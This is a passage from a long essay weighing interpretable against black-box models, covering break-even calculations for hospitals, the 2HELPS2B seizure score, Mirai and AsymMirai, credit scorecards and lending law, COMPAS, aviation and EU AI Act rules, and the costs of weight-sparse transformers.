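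The juries and the slider studies both asked people to treat the accuracy of each system as known. But a flaw can make a model less accurate in use than it was in testing. People who want the most accurate decisions might prefer a readable model if inspecting it prevents enough errors, so their stated preference for accuracy doesn't settle which model a hospital should choose.

### London and Rudin

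The philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that medicine should put accuracy first. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Patients benefit from correct diagnoses and effective treatment, whether or not anybody can explain them.
2. Doctors already use treatments whose mechanism nobody understands, because trials have shown that they work.
3. Careful validation can show that a model works, as a trial does for a treatment.
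4. A hospital should therefore prefer a validated black box to a less accurate model that people can read.

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* predates London's article but contains a reply to the third step. Rudin argues that validation can miss errors that a person would catch by reading the model. She also argues that hospitals don't usually face the choice in the fourth step, because on structured data a readable model is often about as accurate as a black box.

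The comparison with drugs depends on what kind of validation London's argument requires. In a drug trial, researchers give patients the drug and see what happens. Most tests of predictive models use old records instead, and such a test would not have revealed the asthma pattern. A closer equivalent would be to let some hospitals use the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those at other hospitals. If the model led doctors to send asthmatics home, this trial could detect the harm.

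London's argument is much stronger for a model that has passed a trial of this kind. But a trial could show an overall benefit without revealing harm to a small group. It also exposes a flaw only after the flaw has harmed patients, whereas a specialist who reads the model may find it beforehand.

The drug analogy also shows a risk of relying on models that people don't understand. Nussberger and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who uses the term "intellectual debt" for answers that people accept without understanding them. A drug with an unknown mechanism may be safe on its own but dangerous in combination with another. Similarly, a diagnostic model might work well until a hospital connects it to another model that decides who gets a scarce treatment.

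Grote and Buchholz think the right choice depends on the task, and is often easy when the task is well specified. They give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Scientists can treat its predictions as hypotheses and test them by experiment, so accuracy matters more than interpretability. The case for an interpretable model is stronger when nobody checks individual predictions. If a model wrongly rates a patient as low risk, the hospital may not find out until the patient returns in worse condition.

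### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers could measure, such as how often people find harmful patterns in readable models that they would have missed in black boxes. Researchers could plant known flaws in a dataset, train both kinds of model on it and give the models to separate teams of specialists. The teams with black boxes should be allowed to use post-hoc explanations and to test the model on different groups of patients. The result would support London if these teams found as many flaws as the others, and Rudin if they found far fewer.

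The experiment should also count false alarms, in which a specialist sees a surprising curve and "corrects" a pattern that is real, which would make the model less accurate. A readable model helps only if specialists can usually tell a misleading pattern from a real one.

Planting flaws in a model can't show how common real flaws are. To estimate that, specialists could inspect readable models that have passed ordinary validation and write down the patterns they suspect are flaws. Later outcomes would show how many suspicions were correct.

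The most direct evidence would come from a trial in which some doctors use the simple model and others use the black box. Grote and Buchholz raise the possibility that an expert with a readable model could be more accurate than a more powerful black box, although they doubt that current user studies support this. In the apartment experiments, people with the clear model did no better overall than people with the black box, and did worse on the unusual apartments.

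### A break-even calculation

Until such evidence exists, a hospital has to make its own estimate. Suppose it screens 10,000 patients a year, and 500 of them have the disease. In tests, the black box detects 90% of the ill patients and the simple model detects 87%, with the same number of false alarms. At those rates, the black box would find 450 ill patients and the simple model 435, so the hospital would miss 15 more cases a year with the simple model.

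Now suppose the training data contain a misleading pattern that affects 60 of the 500 ill patients. The tests don't reveal it, but once the hospital uses the black box, the model finds 30 of the 60 instead of the expected 54, and its total falls from 450 to 426. The simple model also learned the pattern, but a specialist notices and corrects it, so that model still finds 435, nine more than the black box.

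The hospital doesn't know in advance whether there is such a flaw. Let q be the chance that the flaw exists and that only the readable model reveals it. If nobody notices the flaw in either model, it harms both about equally and the black box keeps its lead. If another check reveals it in the black box, the hospital can correct both models. On average, then, the readable model prevents 24q missed cases, and the two choices break even when

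24q = 15, so q = 15/24 = 0.625

The hospital should choose the simple model only if it thinks q is above 62.5%. If the performance gap were one point instead of three, the simple model would miss only five more cases, and the break-even value of q would be 5/24, or about 21%.

q is easier to estimate in parts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a serious flaw exists, a 60% chance that a specialist would recognise and correct it in the readable model, and a 70% chance that no other check would find it in the black box. Then q is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. With these numbers, interpretability is worth a loss of about one percentage point, but not three.

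A hospital could estimate the product of the first two parts from its own experience. If specialists had inspected ten earlier models and found serious flaws in three, the product would be about 0.3, as in this example. Ten models is a small sample, so the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

### Changing the assumptions

The result is sensitive to the numbers:

| Assumptions | Cost of the simple model | Cost of the flaw | Break-even q |
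|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of three points | 15 | 24 | 0.625 |
| Gap of one point | 5 | 24 | 0.21 |
| Gap of five points | 25 | 24 | none |
| Gap of three points, flaw affects 150 ill patients | 15 | 60 | 0.25 |
| Gap of three points, cases missed through the flaw count double | 15 | 48 | 0.31 |
| Gap of three points over three years, flaw found after one year | 45 | 24 | none |

"None" means that the black box is better even if the flaw certainly exists. This happens in the last row because the hospital loses 15 cases a year for as long as it uses the simple model, but the black box's flaw does harm only until somebody discovers it. Good monitoring therefore strengthens the case for the black box. If nobody discovered the flaw, the hospital would lose 45 cases over three years with the simple model and 72 from the flaw, and the break-even value would again be 0.625.

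A hospital might count some missed cases double because the harm falls unevenly. The simple model's 15 extra missed cases are 3% of all ill patients. The 24 cases missed because of the flaw are 40% of the ill patients in one group, which may already receive worse care. Some people would consider this worse than 24 missed cases spread across all patients.

A model may also have more than one flaw. Caruana and colleagues found three suspicious patterns in the pneumonia data. If a model could have three independent flaws, each with a q of 0.21, and each would cause 24 missed cases if present, reading the model would prevent an average of 3 × 0.21 × 24 ≈ 15 missed cases, enough to make up for the three-point gap.

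The gap is also uncertain. If the hospital measured it on 500 ill patients, and the two detection rates have a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 4.8 points. The break-even value could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.0, and testing the models on more patients may be more useful than arguing about q.

False alarms can also change the answer. If the simple model wrongly flags one percentage point more of the 9,500 healthy patients in the example, 95 more people will have unnecessary tests every year. Comparing the models then requires judging how many unnecessary tests are as bad as one missed case.

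### Using both models

The most cautious way for a hospital to benefit from both models is to train the black box as a benchmark and never use it on patients. The benchmark shows how large the performance gap is, and the cases where the models disagree may show what the simple model lacks. For example, builders might find that the simple model misses patients with a particular pair of symptoms and add a term for that pair. If this raised detection from 87% to 89%, the break-even value would fall from 0.625 to 0.21. The hospital would still give up any further improvement the black box offered.

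Another arrangement is to let the simple model handle clear cases and refer uncertain ones to the black box. This resembles an override controller with the roles reversed, since the simple model is normally in charge. Suppose the simple model is uncertain about 1,500 of the 10,000 patients, and 160 of the 500 ill patients are among them. The two models find these numbers of ill patients:

| Cases | Ill patients | Found by simple model | Found by black box |
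|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 340 | 330 | 332 |
| Uncertain | 160 | 105 | 118 |
| All | 500 | 435 | 450 |

With referral, the hospital finds 330 + 118 = 448 ill patients, two fewer than with the black box alone. If a third of the patients affected by the flaw are among the uncertain cases, the flaw makes the hospital miss 8 cases instead of 24. Referral is therefore better than the black box alone if q is above 2/16, or 0.125. It is also better than the simple model alone, because it finds 13 more ill patients and misses at most 8 because of the flaw.

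Referral is the better choice with these numbers because nearly all of the black box's advantage is in the uncertain cases. If its advantage were the same for clear and uncertain cases, referral would find only about five more ill patients than the simple model, and it would beat the simple model only if q were below about 0.6. A hospital can use its test data to check where the advantage is before it decides.

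Van der Veer and colleagues suggest running a simple model alongside a complex one and showing users both results. A doctor could then review the patients on whom the models disagree. Suppose both models detect 425 of the ill patients, the simple model alone detects another 10, and the black box alone detects another 25. If doctors judge 80% of those 35 disputed cases correctly, the hospital finds 425 + 28 = 453 ill patients, compared with 435 for the simple model and 450 for the black box. To beat the black box, doctors need to judge more than 25 of the 35 cases (71%) correctly.

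This arrangement can also reveal flaws in the black box. Once a specialist has corrected the asthma pattern in the simple model, that model will rate many asthmatics as high risk while the black box still rates them as low risk. Doctors would see the two models repeatedly disagree about asthmatics. But if nobody has corrected the simple model, both models may make the same mistake, and doctors would see no disagreement to alert them to it.

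Reviewing disagreements takes time. If the models disagree on 4% of patients, doctors have 400 cases to review each year, and most will probably involve healthy patients, because 95% of those screened are healthy. The apartment experiments suggest that doctors should record their own judgement before they see either model's answer, so that a wrong prediction is less likely to influence them.

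## What has been chosen in medicine, credit, courts and aviation

Organisations rarely publish a calculation weighing lost performance against the benefits of interpretability when they choose a model. Some have chosen an interpretable model because it performed almost as well as the alternatives, and others because a regulator made black boxes harder to use. Only the first kind of choice is evidence that interpretable models predict well.

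### A seizure score that doctors can add up

Patients with a serious brain injury can have seizures that nobody at the bedside can see. Doctors detect them with continuous EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity for hours or days. This monitoring is expensive, so hospitals have to decide who gets it and for how long.

Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, built a points score for this decision from 5,427 recordings. They named it 2HELPS2B, a mnemonic for its six items:

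| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Lateralised periodic discharges, or either of two related patterns | 1 |
| A previous seizure | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges (isolated abnormal spikes) | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than twice a second | 1 |
| A repeating pattern with extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity | 1 |

The predicted risk of a seizure is 5% for a score of 0, 12% for 1, 27% for 2, 50% for 3, 73% for 4, 88% for 5 and over 95% for 6 or 7. These figures fit a short formula:

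risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score))

Each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. A patient with a previous seizure and lateralised periodic discharges scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 27%. Brief rhythmic discharges would add two points and raise the risk to 73%.

The usual way to make such a score is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights, which can make the predictions worse. Struck and colleagues instead used RiskSLIM, which searches directly for the best whole-number weights, and allowed at most six items. Its score had an AUC of 0.819 and an average calibration error (the difference between predicted and actual risk) of 2.7%. Under the same limits, a more conventional method reached almost the same AUC, 0.821, but its calibration error was 8.9%.

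Without the limits, logistic regression used 21 variables and reached an AUC of 0.837, about 0.02 higher than the simple score. The larger model was also linear, and Struck and colleagues report no comparison with boosted trees or a neural network, so the gap to the best available model could be wider. A specialist also has to recognise the patterns in the recording before the score can be calculated, and this is the hardest part of the job.

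The team made this choice so that doctors could work out the risk by hand, as they already did with a points score for stroke. No regulator required it. *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) later reported an AUC of 0.804 on 2,111 new patients. It also turned the score into a rule for monitoring. After one hour of EEG, a patient with a score of 0 can stop monitoring, a patient with a score of 1 needs 12 hours, and anyone with a higher score needs at least 24. Patients who scored 0 still had a 3.1% risk of a seizure within 72 hours. A hospital that wants this risk below 2% can monitor them for 3.3 hours instead.

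Two hospitals adopted the score. Kingery's *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives* reports that after a year, monitoring time per patient had fallen by 63.6% and the hospitals had saved $6.1 million. Kingery adds that this allows nearly three times as many patients to be monitored, which roughly matches the reduction in time (1/(1 − 0.636) ≈ 2.7). But the article comes from Duke University, where one of the developers works. It mentions no comparison group and gives no figures on patients' health, so it is better evidence that the score saves money than that it saves lives, as the title claims.

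### Mirai and AsymMirai

Mirai is a neural network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from her mammograms. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) investigated how it does this by giving it altered examinations in which one breast was a mirror image of the other. Mirai consistently predicted a low risk, even when the images contained lesions that needed attention, so it must have relied on differences between the two sides.

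The researchers used this finding to build a simpler model. AsymMirai keeps Mirai's first stage, which turns each image into a grid of numerical features. It drops the second stage, a transformer that combines the features in ways nobody can follow. Instead, it compares the left and right breast at matching locations, finds the area where they differ most in each of the two standard views, and averages the two differences. The result is the risk score. On the same screening examinations, the AUCs were:

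| Prediction period | Mirai | AsymMirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 3 years | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 5 years | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Donnelly and colleagues describe the two models' performance as similar and note that the confidence intervals overlap. But both models scored the same women, and all three differences are statistically significant in a paired test.

A loss of 0.05 is also large compared with Mirai's advantage over Tyrer-Cuzick, an older clinical risk model. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a separate comparison by Arasu and colleagues, in which Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67 and Tyrer-Cuzick had 0.61. If AsymMirai also trailed Mirai by 0.05 in that population, choosing AsymMirai would give up most of that advantage.

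In return, a radiologist can see which area produced the score. Donnelly and colleagues show three women whom AsymMirai wrongly rated as moderate or high risk. The highlighted areas pointed to the causes, which were an implant missing from one view, a badly positioned breast and harmless calcium deposits. Mirai also gave two of these women high scores, but a radiologist could not have seen from its output that anything was wrong. AsymMirai is still only partly interpretable, because it shows where the breasts differ but not what its first stage measured there.

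AsymMirai did much better on women for whom it highlighted the same tissue in successive examinations, with a three-year AUC of 0.92 in 183 such women. Consistent highlighting could be a useful sign of when to trust the model, but the group is small and may be easier to predict, so the figure is not comparable with Mirai's 0.72 for everyone.

Both models performed worse for African American women than for white women. Over three years, Mirai's AUC was 0.69 for African American women and 0.77 for white women, while AsymMirai's was 0.63 and 0.73. Being able to see the highlighted area did not remove this difference. Mirai can also perform worse in new places. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports an AUC of 0.63 among 3,110 Mexican women, and 0.55 for the 685 whose images came from one make of machine, although the 0.55 estimate is very uncertain.

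### An interpretable network for reading EEGs

An interpretable model doesn't always perform worse on medical signals. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that classifies EEG patterns by comparing them with example recordings that doctors can inspect. In Duke University's *AI Helps Medical Professionals Read Confusing EEGs to Save Lives*, a researcher says the interpretable model was "actually more accurate".

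The team then tested clinicians with and without the model's help. Their accuracy was 71% with it and 47% without it, according to Xi and Shroff (2024), in *Artificial intelligence may improve the accuracy of physicians' electroencephalogram interpretations*. This is a large improvement, but to find out how much of it came from the examples, researchers would have to give another group the same predictions without the examples.

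### Black boxes in hospitals

Many hospitals use neural networks that nobody can interpret. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, about 106,000 women had either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening supported by a commercial AI system. The system marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that most needed only one radiologist. With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. London's argument for black boxes depends on evidence from trials like this one.

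The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, mostly for medical images. In 2025 it authorised Clairity Breast, which predicts five-year breast cancer risk from a mammogram, as Mirai does. The FDA does not require such devices to be interpretable. Its draft guidance of January 2025 asks manufacturers to describe the model and its data, report how well it performs in different groups of patients, and tell users its limits.

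US law favours readable models in one situation. Software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. A GAM for pneumonia risk could meet the review condition more easily than a neural network. But the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so AsymMirai has no such advantage over Mirai.

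### Credit scorecards

Lenders have used points scores for decades, and Hoadley's work at Fair Isaac suggests that they lost little by doing so. In a report to Breiman that Rudin quotes, Hoadley said that models with anywhere from 27 to 36 borrower characteristics performed equally well on test data. He then tried to capture interactions by adding small adjustments for overlapping groups of borrowers, but nothing improved on the single scorecard. That scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

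Breiman was not convinced, and called interpretability "a sellable item" for clients who like to know what is going on. One weakness of the comparison is that Hoadley doesn't say whether the network, which a different researcher at the company had built earlier, was tuned as much as the scorecard.

In 2018 the company, by then called FICO, organised a public test, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, with Google and several universities. Contestants received the credit histories of thousands of people with home-equity loans. They had to build a black-box model that predicted who would default, and then explain it.

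A Duke University team that included Cynthia Rudin found after about a week that the accuracy of deep networks and linear models differed by less than 1%, which was within sampling error. The team therefore broke the contest rules and entered an interpretable model, made up of several small models that a customer could understand one at a time, with an interactive display. The judges could not use the display, and the team did not win, but FICO ran its own evaluation and gave the team a separate award.

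Before the competition's winners were announced, the audience voted on a hypothetical choice between a human surgeon who could explain everything but had a 15% chance of killing the patient, and a robot that could explain nothing but had a 2% chance. All but one person chose the robot. That choice is reasonable if the robot really is safer, but in the competition there was almost no difference in performance between explainable and unexplainable models.

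### The loss in money

Because lenders care about profit as well as accuracy, researchers have estimated how much return lenders lose by using interpretable models. They used a large trade credit insurer's records of European companies, training models on data through 2019 and testing them on data from 2020 to 2022. In their simulation, a lender invested €100 in every company that a model graded as safe enough.

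The most profitable black box, a neural network, earned 0.14 to 0.21 percentage points a year more than the most profitable GAM, or €140,000 to €210,000 a year on €100 million of loans. Its advantage over older methods such as logistic regression was larger, at roughly 0.25 to 0.30 points. Boosted trees earned no more than the GAMs. The neural network's advantage grew when the lender accepted riskier borrowers and almost vanished when it accepted only the safest.

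The network that earned the most had one of the lowest AUCs, which the design of the simulation may partly explain. In the simulation, each borrower's interest rate depended on the model's own estimate of the risk, up to a limit, and every borrower accepted the rate. A model that overestimated risk could therefore look more profitable than it would be in a real market, where borrowers can go to a cheaper lender. The data also come from one insurer during the pandemic, so the results may not apply to other lenders.

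The choice of measure also mattered when Melsom and de Lange (2022) compared boosted trees with an industry-standard logistic regression. The trees increased the AUC by only 1%, but increased the area under the precision-recall curve by 19%. This second measure reflects how many of the borrowers a model flags actually default. A lender that looked only at the AUC could wrongly conclude that the simple model performed almost as well.

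Some lenders may prefer to constrain a black box instead of replacing it. In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso describe a test of boosted trees on loans from LendingClub, a US lending platform. They forced the model to follow financial common sense, for example by never letting a higher income raise the predicted risk. Accuracy fell only in the second decimal place.

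However, the constrained model also pulled its predictions towards the average, so it was worse at identifying very safe and very risky borrowers. Some younger people with high incomes received higher risk estimates than before. A reader could be sure which way income affected the prediction, but the model was still a black box. In the trade-credit study, similar constraints on ten of a GAM's curves did not reduce its returns, and the GAM remained readable.

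### Giving reasons for a refusal

US law makes black-box models harder to use for lending, though it doesn't forbid them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

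A scorecard makes it easy for a lender to give the reasons for a credit decision. Suppose an applicant scores 30 points below average for high card balances, 12 below for a short credit history and 5 below for recent applications. The lender can list these reasons in that order, and they are accurate because the lender calculates the score from these points. Comparing each factor with the average is one of the methods the commentary accepts.

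With boosted trees, the effect of a high balance may depend on everything else in the application. The lender then needs a post-hoc method to divide the score among the factors, and different methods can give different answers. If the notice names a factor that made little difference, it may be inaccurate, and the applicant may spend a year fixing the wrong problem.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that an algorithm's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from complying fully. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents, so a lender should check the status of any circular before relying on it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

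Such rules can influence the choice of model even when they don't mention it. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, argues that lenders simplify their models when they can't predict what they will have to disclose. It warns that this can lead to mispriced loans and fewer loans for unusual applicants. A lender that simplifies for this reason may accept a model that performs worse in order to avoid legal risk.

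Financial firms have adopted models they don't fully understand. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso cite a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 75% of UK firms already used AI, and 46% of those firms said they only partly understood it. The survey covered all uses of AI in finance, so it doesn't show how many firms make lending decisions with models they only partly understand.

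### COMPAS and a three-line rule

Some US courts use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when they decide on bail, sentences or parole. The company that sells it has never published the full calculation. Angelino and colleagues (2018) trained an alternative on records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if any of these is true:

- The person has more than three prior crimes.
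- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior crimes.

The list predicts no arrest in every other case, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. Dressel and Farid (2018) measured COMPAS at 65.4% on records from the same county, and a formula that used only age and number of prior convictions reached 66.8%. Neither figure is impressive, since about 55% of the people in the data did not reoffend and a model that always predicted "no" would be right that often. There is no sign that courts gain any accuracy by using the commercial product instead of a simpler model.

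COMPAS is a black box largely because its developer keeps the full formula secret. The company's guide for practitioners describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of items such as age, age at first arrest and history of violence. Anybody could check this sum by hand if the company published the weights and the details of each item. Replacing COMPAS with a simpler model would not help defendants if the new model were also secret.

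The secrecy of the COMPAS formula has already led to a disputed explanation of its scores. In 2016, ProPublica journalists analysed the scores and reported that race was linked to them even after accounting for factors such as age and criminal history. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2019) found that this apparent dependence on race disappeared when they modelled the effect of age as a curve instead of a straight line. Race could still influence the score through age and criminal history. If the formula had been public, people could have checked whether it used race directly. They could also have checked for typing errors in a defendant's record, which can change a score without anyone noticing.

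In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that he could not challenge a sentence that relied partly on a COMPAS score whose calculation he could not see. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to continue using COMPAS, as long as the score was not the deciding factor and the judges received written warnings about its limits. The court did not require an interpretable model, although one would apparently have been no less accurate.

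Other courts, including those in New Jersey and Kentucky, have instead chosen the Public Safety Assessment for decisions before trial. It is a points score whose developers publish its nine factors and their weights. Publishing a score makes it easier to object to how it works. For example, anyone can see that Angelino's list treats young men more harshly than young women, and can argue about whether a court should allow that. Being able to read the list doesn't solve the problem that it predicts arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes.

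### Frozen models in aircraft

In aviation, regulators must approve safety-critical software before anyone flies with it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out what it expects from machine learning in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. In November 2025 it proposed formal guidance on trustworthy AI.

Under the concept paper, an applicant first defines the conditions in which the model will work and shows that the training data cover them. The applicant then must show that the model will perform well on new data and that small changes in the input won't cause unacceptable changes in the output. Users must also get explanations suited to their task. For example, a pilot might need a short reason during the flight, while an investigator would need detailed records afterwards. The paper covers only models that stop learning before approval.

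SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been developing a joint standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. It focuses on models that developers train in advance and then freeze. Developers must trace the model back to its requirements and show that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they tested.

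Neither document bans neural networks or requires an interpretable model, but both make a small, frozen model much easier to approve. Verifiers can prove more about a small network, as with the 300-unit networks for ACAS Xu. A small model also makes it easier to guarantee that the computer will always respond in time. A developer who retrains the model has to produce much of the evidence again, which removes most of the benefit of a model that keeps learning.

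It is hard to determine how much performance is lost by choosing a more interpretable model. A hospital can compare a points score with a black box on the same records, but an aircraft maker has little reason to build a large model that it doesn't expect to get approved. The small networks in aviation therefore show what regulators will accept, and a larger model might still perform better.

### What the EU AI Act requires

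The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, some that courts and police use, and, in the Act as passed in 2024, many medical devices. The Act leaves aircraft mostly to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, which includes being able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override it.

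The EU AI Act does not require an interpretable model. Article 13 covers interpreting a system's output, and suppliers must describe the system's ability to explain that output only "where applicable". Article 14 refers to the "interpretation tools and methods available", which suggests that lawmakers expected some users to rely on post-hoc explanations. A bank could probably comply with boosted trees and a good explanation method, although regulators and courts have not yet decided how closely such an explanation must match the model.

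Article 86 also gives a person significantly affected by a high-risk system the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. EU data protection law already gives a similar right. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check on a woman who wanted a mobile phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed that the details were a trade secret, a court or regulator would have to weigh that claim against the woman's rights. So publishing a model, which would have helped defendants check COMPAS, doesn't by itself satisfy the European duty to explain.

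The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Lenders can use the delay to measure the gap on their own loans. If it is close to zero, they can switch to a GAM and avoid having to defend post-hoc explanations. If it is closer to the 0.2 percentage points in the trade-credit study, they will have to compare the lost return with the cost of defending those explanations.

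## Paying for legibility in language models

A hospital can often replace a black box with a GAM and lose little accuracy, but no model simple enough to fit on a sheet of paper can replace a large language model. Rudin's case for simple models depends on the data being noisy, and she accepts that very complex networks dominate in language, where there is little noise. Developers who want legibility therefore keep the network and try to make its internal calculations, its answers, or the reasoning it writes before answering easier to read. Each approach lowers accuracy, adds computing time, or both.

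### Setting most of the weights to zero

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, in which each token has a long list of numbers that each layer in turn reads and updates. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron can read and change the whole list. Many researchers suspect that these networks store concepts as overlapping patterns, which would explain why a single neuron often responds to unrelated things.

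Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers at OpenAI in which each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The network starts out dense, and the share of weights kept usually falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

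The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. Each task is a choice between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest part of the network that can still make the choice. It switches off a neuron or channel by freezing it at its average value over the training text, and learns which ones to switch off by minimising a combination of the prediction error and the number left on. The surviving part, called a circuit, has to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

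The researchers measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights that connect its parts. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted the training text about equally well. The researchers also did the reverse test, switching off the circuit and leaving the rest of the network alone. Performance on the task fell sharply, so the model depends on these circuits.

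### Two circuits that people can read

In the circuit for closing a string, one early neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A person could work through it by hand, so for this one task the model meets Lipton's strictest standard of interpretability.

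Another circuit determines whether a list in Python should end with one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail when a very long list dilutes the average or when unmatched brackets in an earlier comment inflate it. The model made both mistakes when they tested it. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so reading the sparse model had revealed a fault in models that nobody could read. The pneumonia team got the same benefit from its rule learner.

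Reading the circuits took a lot of work, however. The researchers picked three because they looked simple, and still spent about a day on each. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers think the circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing what task to look for.

### The price of a sparse model

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of comparable capability, both to train and to run. If the dense model cost $1 million to train, the sparse one would cost $100 million to $1 billion.

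Better software could reduce this penalty, but part of it comes from the hardware. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the other units. When the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip must either multiply blocks that are mostly zeros or use the slower units. A chip designed for sparse models would still need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place. Training also requires extra computation because the program calculates updates even for weights set to zero, since any of them might become nonzero again.

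For a model of fixed size, making it sparser improves interpretability and worsens its predictions. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones the same improves both, which suggests that scale could help. But the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and it concludes that sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". A company that wants a capable assistant can't get readable internals by accepting a slightly lower score, because no sparse model is close to capable enough.

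The researchers also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. As in distillation, the sparse model learns to match the dense model's outputs, but it must also match its intermediate calculations. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, so it is too early to say whether this would work on a large one. The researchers suggest trying it on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, to limit the computing needed.

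### How many of the remaining weights make sense

The tasks used to find small circuits were chosen by hand, so the circuits don't show that people can understand most of a sparse model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead sampled nonzero weights and asked whether a short description could capture when each one matters.

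To describe where a weight matters, researchers remove it, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and show them to another language model. That model writes candidate rules as short Python functions. One weight, for example, mattered mostly around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted". A rule passes only if it applies to at most half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies must also recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else must recover no more than 25%.

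They tested the sparse model from OpenAI, a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained on simple stories in 2026, and a small dense model called Pythia-70m. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights whose rule passed on new text:

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 9.0 | 1.5 |
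| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. By the stricter measure, sparsity raised the share of interpretable weights about sixfold, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still had no description that passed reliably. Among the weights that matter most, about a quarter had a description that passed in the sparse models. A description also covers only when a weight matters, so somebody would still have to work out what the weight does in those cases.

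Drori's sparse model attaches an ordinary dense output stage to a sparse core to reduce the performance lost to sparsity. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that this recovers some of what a fully sparse model loses. Other researchers have tried different constraints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists sparse attention and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection, among the ways to build interpretability into a network.

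### Training a model to give checkable answers

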